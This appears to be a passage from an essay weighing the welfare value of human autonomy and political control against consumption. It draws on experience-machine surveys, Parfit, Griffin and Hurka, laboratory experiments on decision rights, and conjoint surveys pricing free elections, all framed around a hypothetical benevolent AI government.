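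Weijers (2019) later tested something close to the original case in *There's No Place Like Home*, which is a set of conference slides, not a peer-reviewed paper. He surveyed Americans online, checked that they were paying attention, and found that 42 per cent of 140 said they would accept a permanent place in a machine. When he added that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent of a separate group of 101 accepted.

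| Test | Situation | People asked | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Original case | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; really in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Already inside; really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Advising Boris; machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
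| Rowland, 2017 | Advising Boris; equal happiness | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers, 2019 | Close to the original case | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers, 2019 | Same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 68% |

Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the thought experiment, so philosophers cannot easily dismiss other people's answers as amateur.

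### What is left of the argument

The experience machine no longer refutes hedonism by itself, because the argument's second premise is that most people would refuse to plug in, and whether they do depends heavily on the wording of the question. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists use such results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against them. That conclusion goes too far, since 58 per cent of respondents in the 2019 survey still turned down a life they were told would be vastly more enjoyable, even after being told to consider only themselves. Some of them probably misunderstood the question or feared change, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. Most of the figures fit Rowland's reading that many people value both pleasure and reality, and choose according to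 how much of each is at stake.

The experiments give less support to the idea that people value human control. People were more willing to accept the offer when a pill replaced the machine and when refusing no longer meant staying with family and friends. Those changes make the choice more like the managed country, where people still live in the real world with each other.

Two of the Boris surveys differ on autonomy. In a 2011 version, which Weijers describes in his notes, people in the machine really made their own decisions, and 60 per cent of 124 students recommended it. In the later version, people only felt as though they did, and 55 per cent of 77 students recommended it. The surveys used different students in different years, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so they are not good evidence that real choice mattered much to the students. Neither version mentioned power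 over society.

In 2021 K. Inglis asked students at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies pure pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that we should want to achieve. Consumption and survival could be secure in such a world. But the idea of permanent, drug-like bliss may have put the students off. The scenario also removes friendship and knowledge along with control, so the answers can't show which loss they minded.

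### Parfit's three kinds of theory

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show whether a real life is good for people only because they want it. If people refuse the machine because they want real lives, an economist can say that this desire is what makes a real life good for them. But some people want to plug in, and on a simple preference theory the machine would be good for them. Nozick rejected that conclusion in 1989, when he wrote that connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it".

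The standard classification of these views into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories comes from Appendix I of Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. An objective list contains things that are good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of possible bads include being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity. Other philosophers explicitly list achievement and autonomy as goods.

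Parfit's discussion of desires shows why someone might want an objective-list theory. If you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope he recovers, and never hear of him again, his recovery fulfills your desire but hardly makes your own life better. Parfit therefore considers counting only desires about one's own life. It is then unclear whether a citizen's wish for her country to govern itself would count, since it is partly about other people.

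In another of his examples, someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure but that you will strongly want every morning for the rest of your life, and you will always have a free supply. Accepting would fulfill a great many strong desires, yet few people would accept. One remedy is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This doesn't help with Forethought's population designed to endorse its dictator, because the designer could shape those preferences too. An objective-list theory can still count the population's lack of liberty as a loss.

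Parfit ends by taking seriously a combined view, on which it is best for people to have things worth having and to want them strongly. On this view, either without the other may have little value, so self-government would do little for people who were indifferent to it. But their contentment would also be worth little to the extent that it came from things not worth wanting, so the view doesn't simply excuse the designer.

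### The case for autonomy and achievement

In his 1986 book *Well-Being*, James Griffin lists the elements of a good life as accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations and what makes a life distinctively human, including autonomy. He argues that people value choosing their own course through life, apart from how well they choose. He would not let somebody else take charge of his life even if he kept making a mess of it and they would do better. His objection applies directly to rule by a benevolent AI, since the main argument for it is that the AI would do better. Griffin explains the list partly by what informed people would want, which puts his view between Parfit's desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories.

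Thomas Hurka's 1987 article "Why Value Autonomy?" gives a more precise reason. Hurka thinks it is good to be an agent, someone who intentionally brings facts about. A woman who becomes a doctor because no other career is open to her brings about one fact, that she is a doctor. If she had chosen medicine from ten careers, she would also have brought it about that she is not a lawyer, a farmer and so on. Her life might look the same from outside, but she would be responsible for more of it. This explains why an unused option can matter, and why it matters less if it barely differs from the option taken.

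His argument supports control over one's own life better than it supports a vote. The doctor chooses her own career, but no voter in a large country decides an outcome alone. A defender of political voice could reply that voters bring about results jointly, as the members of an orchestra perform a symphony. That seems right to me only for groups whose members know what they are doing together, and many electorates don't.

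Achievement also gives a weaker reason to object to disempowerment than it seems to. Hurka values difficult and complex achievements, including success in hard games with trivial goals. People without any political control could still play chess superbly and climb dangerous mountains, but they would lose the achievements that depend on public power, such as founding a just institution or ending a war.

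### How hedonists reply

Roger Crisp accepts that the experience machine is a problem for hedonists and states the problem in a way that avoids status quo bias. He compares two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, a person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and in the other a machine makes it seem so. A hedonist must say that the two lives are equally good for the person living them. In his 2006 article "Hedonism Reconsidered", Crisp defends that conclusion by questioning where the intuition that the real accomplishments make a life better comes from. Early human groups that admired successful hunters would have eaten better, so people may have inherited a habit of prizing accomplishment that isn't evidence of its value. Caring about accomplishment for its own sake may also make people happier than pursuing happiness directly.

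Evolution presumably shaped people's attitude to pleasure as well. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that accomplishment is good, a hedonist has to explain why it doesn't also discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Hedonists like Crisp can answer that we know pleasure is good directly, by feeling it. The evolutionary argument therefore weakens the intuition about the two lives for people who already find pleasure special, but it probably won't persuade anyone else.

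Fred Feldman revises hedonism instead. His 2004 book *Pleasure and the Good Life* treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased that something is so. In one version of his theory, being pleased about something true is worth more than being pleased about something false. Suppose pleasure in a falsehood counts for a tenth as much. A man in the machine who is pleased to degree 10 that his wife loves him, when she doesn't, gets 1 unit of welfare. An equally pleased man whose wife does love him gets 10.

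This amendment handles the tank, but it lets something other than experience affect welfare. It doesn't help with the managed country, where people take pleasure in real friends and real mountains, so the adjustment doesn't lower their welfare. Fanciullo (2020) describes a further amendment, "objective hedonism", on which the worth of what a person enjoys also affects how much the enjoyment adds to their well-being. Enjoying self-government could then count for more than enjoying a game. But a theorist would need something very like an objective list to say which enjoyments have more worth, and losing self-government would still not directly lower the welfare of people who had stopped caring about it.

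### Are the lists arbitrary?

Critics complain that objective-list theorists name the things that are good for people without explaining why those things belong together. They ask why a list that includes autonomy should not also include courage or royal descent.

List theorists answer that every theory of welfare rests on some claim it can't explain. A hedonist has a list of one item and can say no more about why pleasure is good than a list theorist can about why knowledge is. This is a fair reply, but someone with five items has five claims to defend, and a theory that adds an item whenever an example seems to require one is very hard to refute. Hurka's 1993 book *Perfectionism* offers a unifying principle, that the good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as practical and theoretical reason. This principle includes autonomy, because it exercises practical reason,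 and excludes royal descent. Critics can still ask why human nature should determine what is good for us, and cruelty may be as natural as reasoning.

Lists by different authors overlap a good deal, which is somewhat reassuring, but most of those authors are academics in rich democracies. People from other traditions might disagree with them about some items, including autonomy.

### What a list requires of a scoring formula

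An objective-list theorist who puts control on the list has to write flow utility as a function of at least two inputs, u(c, a), where c is consumption and a could be the share of important decisions that people can make and revise. The theorist also needs a rule for trading one input against the other, which the list doesn't supply.

The choice of rule can matter more than the size of the loss. Take Jones's utility function with γ = 2, which is 7 − 1/c, and suppose that a person with today's average consumption (c = 1) would need exactly double that to make up for losing all control. Two formulas fit this assumption:

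- If losing control subtracts a fixed amount, u = 7 − 1/c − 0.5(1 − a).
- If it works like losing a share of consumption, u = 7 − 2/(c(1 + a)).

| Rule | Consumption that makes up for lost control, starting from c = 1 | Starting from c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Share of consumption | 2 | 4 |
| Control always comes first | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

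Under the first rule, no amount of consumption can compensate people for losing control once they are twice as rich as the average American is today, so the growth expected from AI would strengthen the case for keeping control. Under the second, twice what they already consume would compensate them at any level of wealth. The third rule protects control completely, but it would also justify letting a whole country starve to prevent the smallest reduction in a. A list theorist who finds that absurd could give control priority only above a minimum level of consumption, but would then have to specify that minimum.

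## Experiments on whether people value making decisions for themselves

Anyone who adds human control to a welfare score has to decide how much consumption that control is worth. We can't estimate this from the experience-machine surveys, because they ask about imaginary lives and respondents don't give up any money for their answers. Economists have therefore run experiments in which people must give up real money to make a decision themselves.

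People often keep decisions for reasons other than valuing the choice itself, which makes that value hard to measure. A patient may insist on choosing her own surgeon simply because she expects to choose better than her insurer would. In that case the right to decide has instrumental value, and a consumption-based measure would pick up the benefit in her health and income. To show that she also values the choice for its own sake, an experimenter has to know what she expects from each arrangement and then find that she keeps the decision even when she expects to do worse. The experimenter also has to rule out other motives, such as a dislike of risk or concern about what the other person earns.

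### Keeping authority at a loss

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a game in which a principal starts with the right to choose one of 36 cards and an agent can only recommend one. One card pays the principal 40 points, another pays the agent 40, and each of these also pays the other player either 20 or 35. A face-up card pays both players 10, and the remaining cards pay nothing. Each player can spend points on searching, which raises their chance of learning what every card is worth. Whoever has the right to choose then picks a card.

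Before the search, the principal can give the agent authority for that round. An agent with authority searches harder, which saves the principal effort, but he will pick his own favourite card if he finds it. To earn the most, principals should therefore keep authority when the agent's favourite card pays them 20 and delegate when it pays them 35.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Principal's average earnings after keeping authority | After delegating | Share of decisions to delegate |
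|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 19.1 | 24.9 | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 18.4 | 26.6 | 42.7% |

In the last two rows, principals kept authority most of the time, even though those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively. Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they thought the agent would search. If those beliefs were right and the principal searched a sensible amount, delegating would have paid better in 68 per cent of the third-row cases where the principal kept authority, and in 92 per cent of such cases in the fourth row. Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance to delegate. In a separate version with 50 rounds and larger gains from delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

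A principal who delegates may find her favourite card and then watch the agent choose his own. His card pays her the same as if she had found nothing, yet principals who had been overruled in this way were much less likely to delegate in the next round, so being overruled seems to have mattered in itself. Losing authority also discouraged people from searching. Depending on the treatment, between 30 and 50 per cent of players without authority did not search at all, although a little searching cost almost nothing.

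Fehr and colleagues suggest that many of these choices came from a wish to avoid regret, since an overruled principal knows she could have had her 40 points. Wanting to avoid regret over a missed payoff is different from valuing authority for its own sake, so the game shows that people are reluctant to delegate but does not cleanly measure how much they value the right to decide.

### A price for the decision itself

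Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed a two-part experiment to find that price. It works as follows:

1. A principal and an agent have a project that may succeed or fail. Whoever holds the decision right chooses between a version that suits the principal and one that suits the agent, and decides how much costly effort to make. More effort makes success more likely.
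2. The principal states what she will do if she keeps the right. She also states the minimum effort she requires from the agent before she will delegate. The agent chooses his effort without seeing this minimum. If he meets it, his choices take effect, and otherwise hers do. She can't influence his effort, so she does best by naming the level at which she is truly indifferent.
3. Her answers define two lotteries. The control lottery contains the payoffs and probabilities that follow from her own choices. The delegation lottery contains those that would follow if the agent made exactly the minimum effort.
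4. In the second part, she faces both as plain lotteries with no decision attached. For each, she states the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place, which economists call its certainty equivalent.
5. If she cared only about payoffs, the two certainty equivalents would match. If the delegation lottery is worth more to her, the difference is the compensation she required for giving up the decision.

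Suppose a principal who keeps control has a 50 per cent chance of $20, ignoring the cost of effort. The agent's version of the project would pay her $16, and she demands enough effort to give it a 75 per cent chance of success. She later values the lottery from keeping control at $9.60 and the lottery from delegating at $11.20. Her premium for the decision right is the difference, $1.60, or 16.7 per cent of $9.60.

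These amounts are invented, but 16.7 per cent is also the average premium that Bartling and colleagues found. A large majority of their participants had a positive premium. Because each participant values both lotteries herself, her attitude to risk affects both valuations. The lotteries also include payoffs for a second person, so concern for the agent's earnings shouldn't create the gap. Bartling and colleagues argue that loss aversion, an illusion of control and confusion don't account for it either.

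The premium was larger when the stakes were higher, so it was not just a small fixed amount for the enjoyment of choosing. People who valued the right highly in one version of the game also tended to do so in others. The premium was also larger when the principal's and agent's interests were closer together, which is surprising because people have less reason to worry about delegating to someone who wants nearly the same things. If this pattern held outside the laboratory, giving an AI benevolent goals would remove many practical reasons to resist its rule without making people care less about deciding for themselves.

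Teams that reach decisions smoothly place much less intrinsic value on the right to decide than individuals do, and often none, while teams whose members disagree place a very high value on it. It is therefore risky to multiply the value an individual places on this right by the size of a population.

### Betting on oneself

Keeping a decision in these games also means exercising power over another player. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed that power. Their participants chose whether a payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants also estimated the chance that each answer was right, so the experimenters could tell which choices lowered a participant's expected earnings.

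Participants bet on themselves 64.9 per cent of the time, but would have done so 56.4 per cent of the time if they had followed their own estimates. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets.

The 2012 working paper of *The Control Premium*, whose percentages differ somewhat, shows how this average arises. The prize was $20, and when one answer seemed more than 20 percentage points likelier to be right, participants almost always bet on it. They gave up expected winnings for control mainly when the loss was small. By the stricter of two counts, 45 of the 69 participants with consistent choices had no premium. Another 18 would pay to rely on themselves, giving up about $3 on average, and 6 would pay to rely on their partner.

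Distrust of an unfamiliar partner might have produced some of the premium, so Owens and colleagues gave some groups more information about the partner's ability. In the best-informed group, the premium almost disappeared when choices were pooled, but the average premium calculated per participant was higher than in the other groups.

Betting on oneself is also not quite the same as holding a decision right. Every participant answered the same quiz whichever bet they chose, so betting on themselves gave them no additional authority. It made their income depend on their own performance, which people might value even if they had no interest in governing anything.

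### Freedom, power or non-interference

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, tried to find out what people are paying for when they pay for a decision right. They define three things the right can provide: freedom, power and non-interference. A person has freedom if her preferences affect her own outcome, and power if they affect somebody else's. She has non-interference if nobody else's preferences affect her outcome.

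They measure each with a formula from information theory. For freedom, if t is what a person might prefer and o is what she might get, it is

F = the sum over all t and o of p(o, t) × log₂[p(o | t) / p(o)],

multiplied, where necessary, by a weight for how much the outcomes differ. Suppose a woman is equally likely to prefer either of two cards. If she always gets the one she prefers, F is 1. If she gets it three times in four, F is 0.19, and if her preference makes no difference, F is zero.

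In the experiment, one player bids for the right to choose a card that determines both players' payoffs. She bids before knowing which card is better for her. If she wins, she finds out and can take the better one. If she loses, the other player chooses without knowing which card she prefers, so she has an even chance of either payoff. In a round where the cards pay her 75 and 25, winning raises her expected payoff from 50 to 75, so a player who cared only about average earnings would bid 25.

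Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's attitude to risk separately and estimated how much of the bid remained unexplained. The unexplained part averaged about 20 per cent of the difference between the good and bad payoffs, or 10 points in this round. To separate the motives, they made the other player indifferent between the cards in some rounds, so winning gave no power. In another treatment, the winner's box held a single card, so winning gave her no choice and only prevented the other player from choosing for her.

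People still bid for that protection. Aversion to interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the treatment and statistical model. The evidence that people wanted freedom or power was weak.

A benevolent AI that always gave people what they preferred could satisfy these definitions. People's preferences would determine their outcomes, so they would have complete freedom in Neri and Rommeswinkel's sense even if they never made a decision. They would also face no interference as long as the AI's own preferences didn't affect the result. Anyone who objects to such an AI must want something else, such as making decisions themselves.

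Some people apparently value making decisions for themselves. In *Don't Patronize Me!*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) asked whether people keep control only to affect the outcome, and found that a fifth of participants turned down help they did not need. They call this a preference for authorship. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) extended Bartling and colleagues' method to participants in France and Japan. Contrary to Neri and Rommeswinkel, they found that neither a desire to affect others nor a desire to avoid being affected by them explained the premium participants placed on decision rights. The motive remains unsettled and may differ between a delegation game and an auction.

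In earlier work by Jeffrey Butler and Joshua Miller, which Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss, participants demanded more compensation for depending on another person if that person could foresee and want the result. If people mainly dislike being subject to someone else's will, they may resist a dictator, or an AI that seems to have aims of its own, much more than gradual disempowerment, in which they slowly lose influence to markets and software that nobody directs.

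### Having a vote

None of these experiments involves politics. Better evidence on political voice comes from Switzerland, where the cantons differ in how easily citizens can call referendums and propose laws. In 2000 the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared the life satisfaction of about 6,000 Swiss residents with an index of these rights that runs from 1 to 6. The share of people reporting the highest satisfaction was nearly three percentage points larger in a canton one point higher on the index, after controlling for income, employment and other characteristics.

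Referendums might make people happier by producing better schools or lower taxes. To separate this effect from procedural utility, the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same cantonal policies but generally cannot vote on them. If only policies mattered, direct democracy should benefit both groups about equally. The association between direct democracy and life satisfaction was about three times as large for citizens, so Frey and Stutzer attribute most of the benefit to the right to take part.

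That inference is weaker than those from the laboratory. Voters may choose policies that favour citizens, and local institutions may affect foreigners and citizens to different degrees. The cantons also differ in language and religion, and the French- and Italian-speaking ones tend to have weaker direct democracy. When David Dorn and colleagues revisited the question in 2008 with other Swiss data and controls for culture, they found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction. Comparing citizens with foreigners is still a clever way to separate the effects of procedure from those of results, but it does not reliably measure how much people value a vote.

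Voting on a rule can also change how people behave under it. In a 2010 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had participants play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The participants then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. A computer either followed the vote or ignored it and chose at random, and the players learned which had happened. Groups with the fine cooperated more when it had come from their own vote. Groups that choose a fine may contain more cooperative people to begin with, but because the computer sometimes ignored the vote, Dal Bó and colleagues could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same rule. They still found more cooperation when the fine had come from the vote.

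This is evidence that self-government has instrumental value. A successful vote may reassure players that others intend to cooperate, or make them feel committed to the result. Autonomy can have a similar effect on individuals. *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating* reports that workers who choose their own terms perform better, beyond the benefit of picking terms that suit them. A growth model that left out these effects could overestimate consumption in a world where people had no say, at least while production still depended on their effort.

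### Paying to avoid a choice

Some people would rather not decide. Angst and Borowiecki (2013, *Delegation and motivation*) ran a delegation game with 130 participants and found that agents regarded being given the decision as a burden. The six participants in the control-premium study who would pay to depend on their partner may have felt the same way.

People also pay to escape moral pressure. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes showed this in 2006 with participants who could divide $10 with a stranger. More than a quarter chose to take $9 and leave without the stranger hearing about the game, even though they could have kept the full $10 by staying and giving nothing. Almost nobody paid to leave in a version where the stranger would not learn about the game even if they stayed, so they wanted to avoid disappointing someone who knew they had a choice.

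Reactions to painful decisions are more complicated. In 2009 Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar compared American and French parents whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had usually made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had usually made it. The Americans felt worse about what had happened but were still reluctant to say that they would have given up the choice. A score based on reported feelings would favour the French arrangement even though the American parents might not have preferred it.

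Such cases do not cancel out the positive premiums, but they make it misleading to put a single price on control. The same person may want to choose her own career but be glad to leave a tragic medical decision or the details of tax law to someone else. Most experiments also let participants hand over one decision and keep the next, which is itself a form of control.

### Machines as delegates

People might react differently to being overruled by an AI than by another person. Much of the relevant research concerns "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on software that predicts better than people do. The journal version of *Don't Patronize Me!* links this aversion to authorship, citing an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. People in the experiment were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if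 only slightly.

This result suggests that some people care about having a part in the decision, but that a small part may satisfy them. A government run by AI could hold consultations and let citizens make small changes to its plans. If a token role is enough to remove people's objections, their willingness to pay for more control will be low even when they have lost nearly all of it.

Reluctance to use an algorithm can also come from doubts about its accuracy. In a 2024 experiment, Radosveta Ivanova-Stenzel and Michel Tolksdorf varied the payment people received for ceding control to an algorithm. Information about its performance made people more willing to cede control, which suggests that doubt was part of the reason for their reluctance, but they still used it less than they should have. Delegation may also appeal to people, because it puts some distance between them and what they want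 done. In a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximizing profit, than when they had to report a die roll themselves.

Neither experiment isolates any value people place on keeping the decision. An experimenter could do that by using an AI as the agent in Bartling and colleagues' game and then asking participants to value the matching lotteries. Comparing the premium with the one for a human agent would show whether people mind giving up a decision less when no other person gains it.

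### From one decision to all of them

Suppose the laboratory premium applied to a complete loss of control, so that people would need 16.7 per cent more consumption to accept it. In Jones's growth model with γ = 2, this is a loss of about 0.14 units of flow utility a year for the average American. The loss would have to exceed 0.98 units for the free world to have higher welfare than a powerless one 55 times as rich, or 0.33 units if the free world grew at 2 per cent a year and the powerless one at 10.

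But participants in these experiments gave up only one choice in a game. They kept every other choice in their lives and could usually decide differently in the next round, so the experiments do not measure how much people value avoiding a complete loss of control. A person who will pay only a few pence for another glass of water would pay far more to avoid losing all her water. The value of control may also rise steeply as people get close to having none, and the premium people place on making one decision in a game gives little indication of how steeply.

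People might value political control either more or less than private choice. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so a citizen might pay less to keep her vote than to keep a choice over her own income. But if everybody loses political control at once, nobody is left who can restore it, and people may care about what that means for their children and their country. Participants in the delegation games were not deciding for future generations.

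The sample is also unusual. Many participants were students at universities in Zurich and Delaware, and people who grew up with less choice might behave differently. Repeating the experiments in more countries would help with this, but larger payments would not solve the other problems, because no experimenter can offer a permanent loss of self-government as an option.

The experiments undermine the assumption that control has no value apart from its results. Many participants paid to keep a decision even when it was trivial and the other player's interests were close to their own. Economists have mostly had to study how much more people would pay for political control through surveys, in which respondents choose between imaginary societies with different incomes and elections.

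## The reply that preferences already count agency

A welfarist can accept the results of these experiments without giving up welfarism. If people pay to keep control of a decision, they want control, and utility can depend on anything people want. Economists can add control to u(c), as they added leisure, and estimate how much consumption people would give up for more control.

Under this approach, the public determines how much weight control gets, and people who find politics tedious count as much as people who love it. The reply also raises a problem for the view that control matters beyond what it does for people, because that view can require a planner to make everybody worse off.

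### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, set out to prove this for every principle that gives weight to something other than individuals' utilities. Their targets include the ideas that rewards should follow merit and that punishments should fit crimes, and also the view that society should look at capabilities instead of utilities. The proof is short:

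1. A planner who is not a welfarist must sometimes prefer one society to another even though every person has the same utility in both. Suppose she prefers society A, which governs itself, to society B, which does not.
2. Give everybody in B slightly more of some good that they all like. Everybody is now better off in B than in A.
3. If the planner's ranking responds smoothly to the amount of that good, a small enough gift will not change her mind.
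4. She therefore chooses A, although everybody would rather live in B.

Suppose everybody has a utility of 6 on Jones's scale in both societies, including whatever value they place on governing themselves. The planner adds a bonus of 0.2 to A because she thinks self-government is good in itself. If utility in B then rises to 6.1, she still ranks A first, by 6.2 to 6.1.

The proof doesn't restrict what utility may include. An economist who includes control because people want it doesn't need to value control separately from utility. Nor does an objective-list theorist who thinks self-government makes people's own lives go better, provided that "utility" means well-being and not the satisfaction of preferences. The proof counts only against the view that human self-government makes the world better without making anyone's life better.

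### Answers to the proof

Someone who holds that view can reject the Pareto principle, and Sen's work on rights gives some reason to do so. The legal scholar Howard Chang keeps the principle but argues in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang, 2000) that Kaplow and Shavell rely on two further assumptions, and that dropping either one leaves room for principles other than welfare.

Step 3 assumes smoothness. Without it, a planner could use self-government as a tiebreaker, preferring A whenever the two societies have exactly equal welfare scores. She would never override a unanimous preference, but an extra cent for each person in B would change her choice, so self-government would have almost no weight.

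The other assumption is that the ranking of two options must not depend on which other options are available. Chang would instead give everyone a right, which they can waive, to the fairest available arrangement. If that arrangement is self-government, society gives it up only when everyone prefers something else. Kaplow and Shavell object that a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone agrees to waive the right, and that otherwise fairness comes first. Since planners can almost never establish that everyone agrees, he expects his rule to lead to nearly the same decisions as fairness alone.

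Chang's rule would let one objector block a handover to a permanent AI government that a billion people wanted. He could soften the rule by choosing a standard of fairness that already takes account of how people fare, as he does when Kaplow and Shavell raise the case of a rich man who vetoes relief for the starving. But then he would do most of the weighing of control against comfort when he chose the standard.

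Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) made a narrower point in a comment on the original article. Social choice theorists usually take welfarism to require both that each society look only at its members' utilities and that every society combine those utilities in the same way, whatever its members' utility functions are. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed that their result covers the second requirement only with extra assumptions, but called the point irrelevant to their purpose because the principles they criticize violate the first.

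It is less clearly irrelevant to value lock-in. When rulers redesign what people want, they change people's utility functions, so comparing the population before and after is more like comparing two societies than two policies in one society. "Everybody prefers B" then has no clear meaning until someone chooses which set of preferences to use.

### What people would need to give up elections

For people whose wishes nobody has redesigned, the welfarist still needs a number. One way to get it is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between bundles of features that the researchers vary at random. If a feature and an increase in income make a society equally more attractive, the feature is worth that much income:

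price of a feature = (effect of the feature) / (effect of one unit of income).

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed 2,000 people each in Brazil, France and the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. Each respondent saw seven pairs of imaginary societies, chose one from each pair and rated both from 0 to 10. The societies differed in the respondent's own income, average income, inequality, whether they had a public health system, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and whether people chose the national government through free elections.

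French and Brazilian respondents were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it had free elections, and Americans were more than 50 points more likely. The table gives prices based on the ratings, in dollars adjusted for differences in local prices.

| | Brazil | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in own income that makes up for losing free elections, as a share of average income | 168% | 236% | 219% |
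| The same, in dollars a month | 2,141 | 9,714 | 13,165 |
| Rise that makes up for losing public health care | 65% | 200% | 54% |
| Rise that makes up for connections mattering more than effort | 15% | 55% | 40% |

The average respondent would thus need roughly three times the average income to accept a society without free elections. The differences between countries in the first row are within the margin of error, since the French figure could plausibly be between about 125 and 350 per cent.

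Averages conceal the minority who did not want elections. Adserà and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of respondents would choose a society without elections over an otherwise identical one with them, though most of this group had only a weak preference. For higher income alone to persuade a majority to give up elections, everybody's income in the undemocratic society would have to rise by about 400 per cent in Brazil and France and 500 per cent in the United States. The French were easier to persuade by other means, and a slight majority gave up elections when only the undemocratic society had public health care and rewarded effort.

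All these prices are extrapolations. The incomes on offer ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so no respondent weighed elections against a gain of more than 45 per cent of average income. Scaling the effect of such small gains up to 219 per cent assumes that the last extra dollar is worth as much as the first.

Jones's utility function allows for diminishing returns. If we treat income as consumption, the American price corresponds to a loss of about 2.2 units of flow utility a year. With log utility, an American would need about nine times today's consumption to make up for that loss, so the powerless world, which is 55 times as rich, still ranks above the free one. With γ = 2, no amount of consumption would be enough, so the free world ranks higher. It would still rank higher if the loss were 1.4 units, the bottom of the American margin of error.

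The survey figure is about fifteen times the 0.14 units implied by the laboratory premium for a single decision. Part of the gap must come from how much more people would lose. But respondents gave up nothing real by choosing democracy in a survey, and they may have read "no free elections" as implying secret police and censorship. The survey also varied people's own incomes separately from the national average, so a higher income made them richer than their neighbours. People may value that more or less than growth that makes everyone rich.

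### Later surveys

Free elections are only one part of political voice. *The value of liberal democracy* (Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) asked people in seven countries (Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden) to weigh income against elections and several other democratic principles. In most countries, respondents would give up free elections only if their incomes more than doubled. But they would typically give up the freedom to demonstrate for about 30 per cent more income, and in many countries a majority would give up other principles, such as limits on the executive, for fairly small gains. Respondents resisted least when a society lost these principles one at a time.

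In *Elections Without Constraints?*, Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern among more than 35,000 people surveyed in 32 countries, including autocracies. Respondents consistently put free and fair elections first but cared less about constraints on the executive. If so, a population might accept a government that it could formally vote out but not otherwise restrain.

The widest differences between countries appear in Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, a working paper based on surveys in Argentina, urban China, urban India, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. It adds personal safety to the features of each society. People in all eight countries valued income and safety to a similar degree. Elections raised the probability of choosing a society by more than 25 points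 in Argentina, Mexico and the United States but by at most 10 in China and India. The average Chinese respondent would give up elections for between a quarter and a third of average income, and the average American for between two and three times average income. (The paper's abstract and introduction give different multiples.)

The growth models leave open whether losing control is like losing a fixed amount of utility or a fixed share of consumption. Results from the same surveys fit the fixed amount better, because elections affected people's choices about equally whatever incomes the imaginary societies offered, while extra income mattered less as incomes rose. If this pattern holds at much higher incomes, the compensation people need for the loss of elections will keep growing as they get richer.

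### Counting the same freedom twice

An economist can't simply add these prices to an existing utility function, because the function may already contain some of what the prices measure. The constant in Jones's function, for example, may include the value of the freedom Americans have now.

If freedom accounts for one of the average American's 6 units of flow utility, the correct adjustment is to subtract one unit from futures in which people lose their freedom. Adding one unit to futures in which they keep it produces the same gap between free and powerless futures, but it also raises an American's loss from death from 6 units to 7. With log utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, this mistake would make Jones's stopping rule end the use of AI after 30 years instead of 40. The rule would then be too cautious about extinction while still not accounting for people's loss of control.

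Subtraction isn't quite right either, since people may value freedom in ways that don't strengthen their wish to survive. A dying woman, for example, may care a great deal whether her country stays free.

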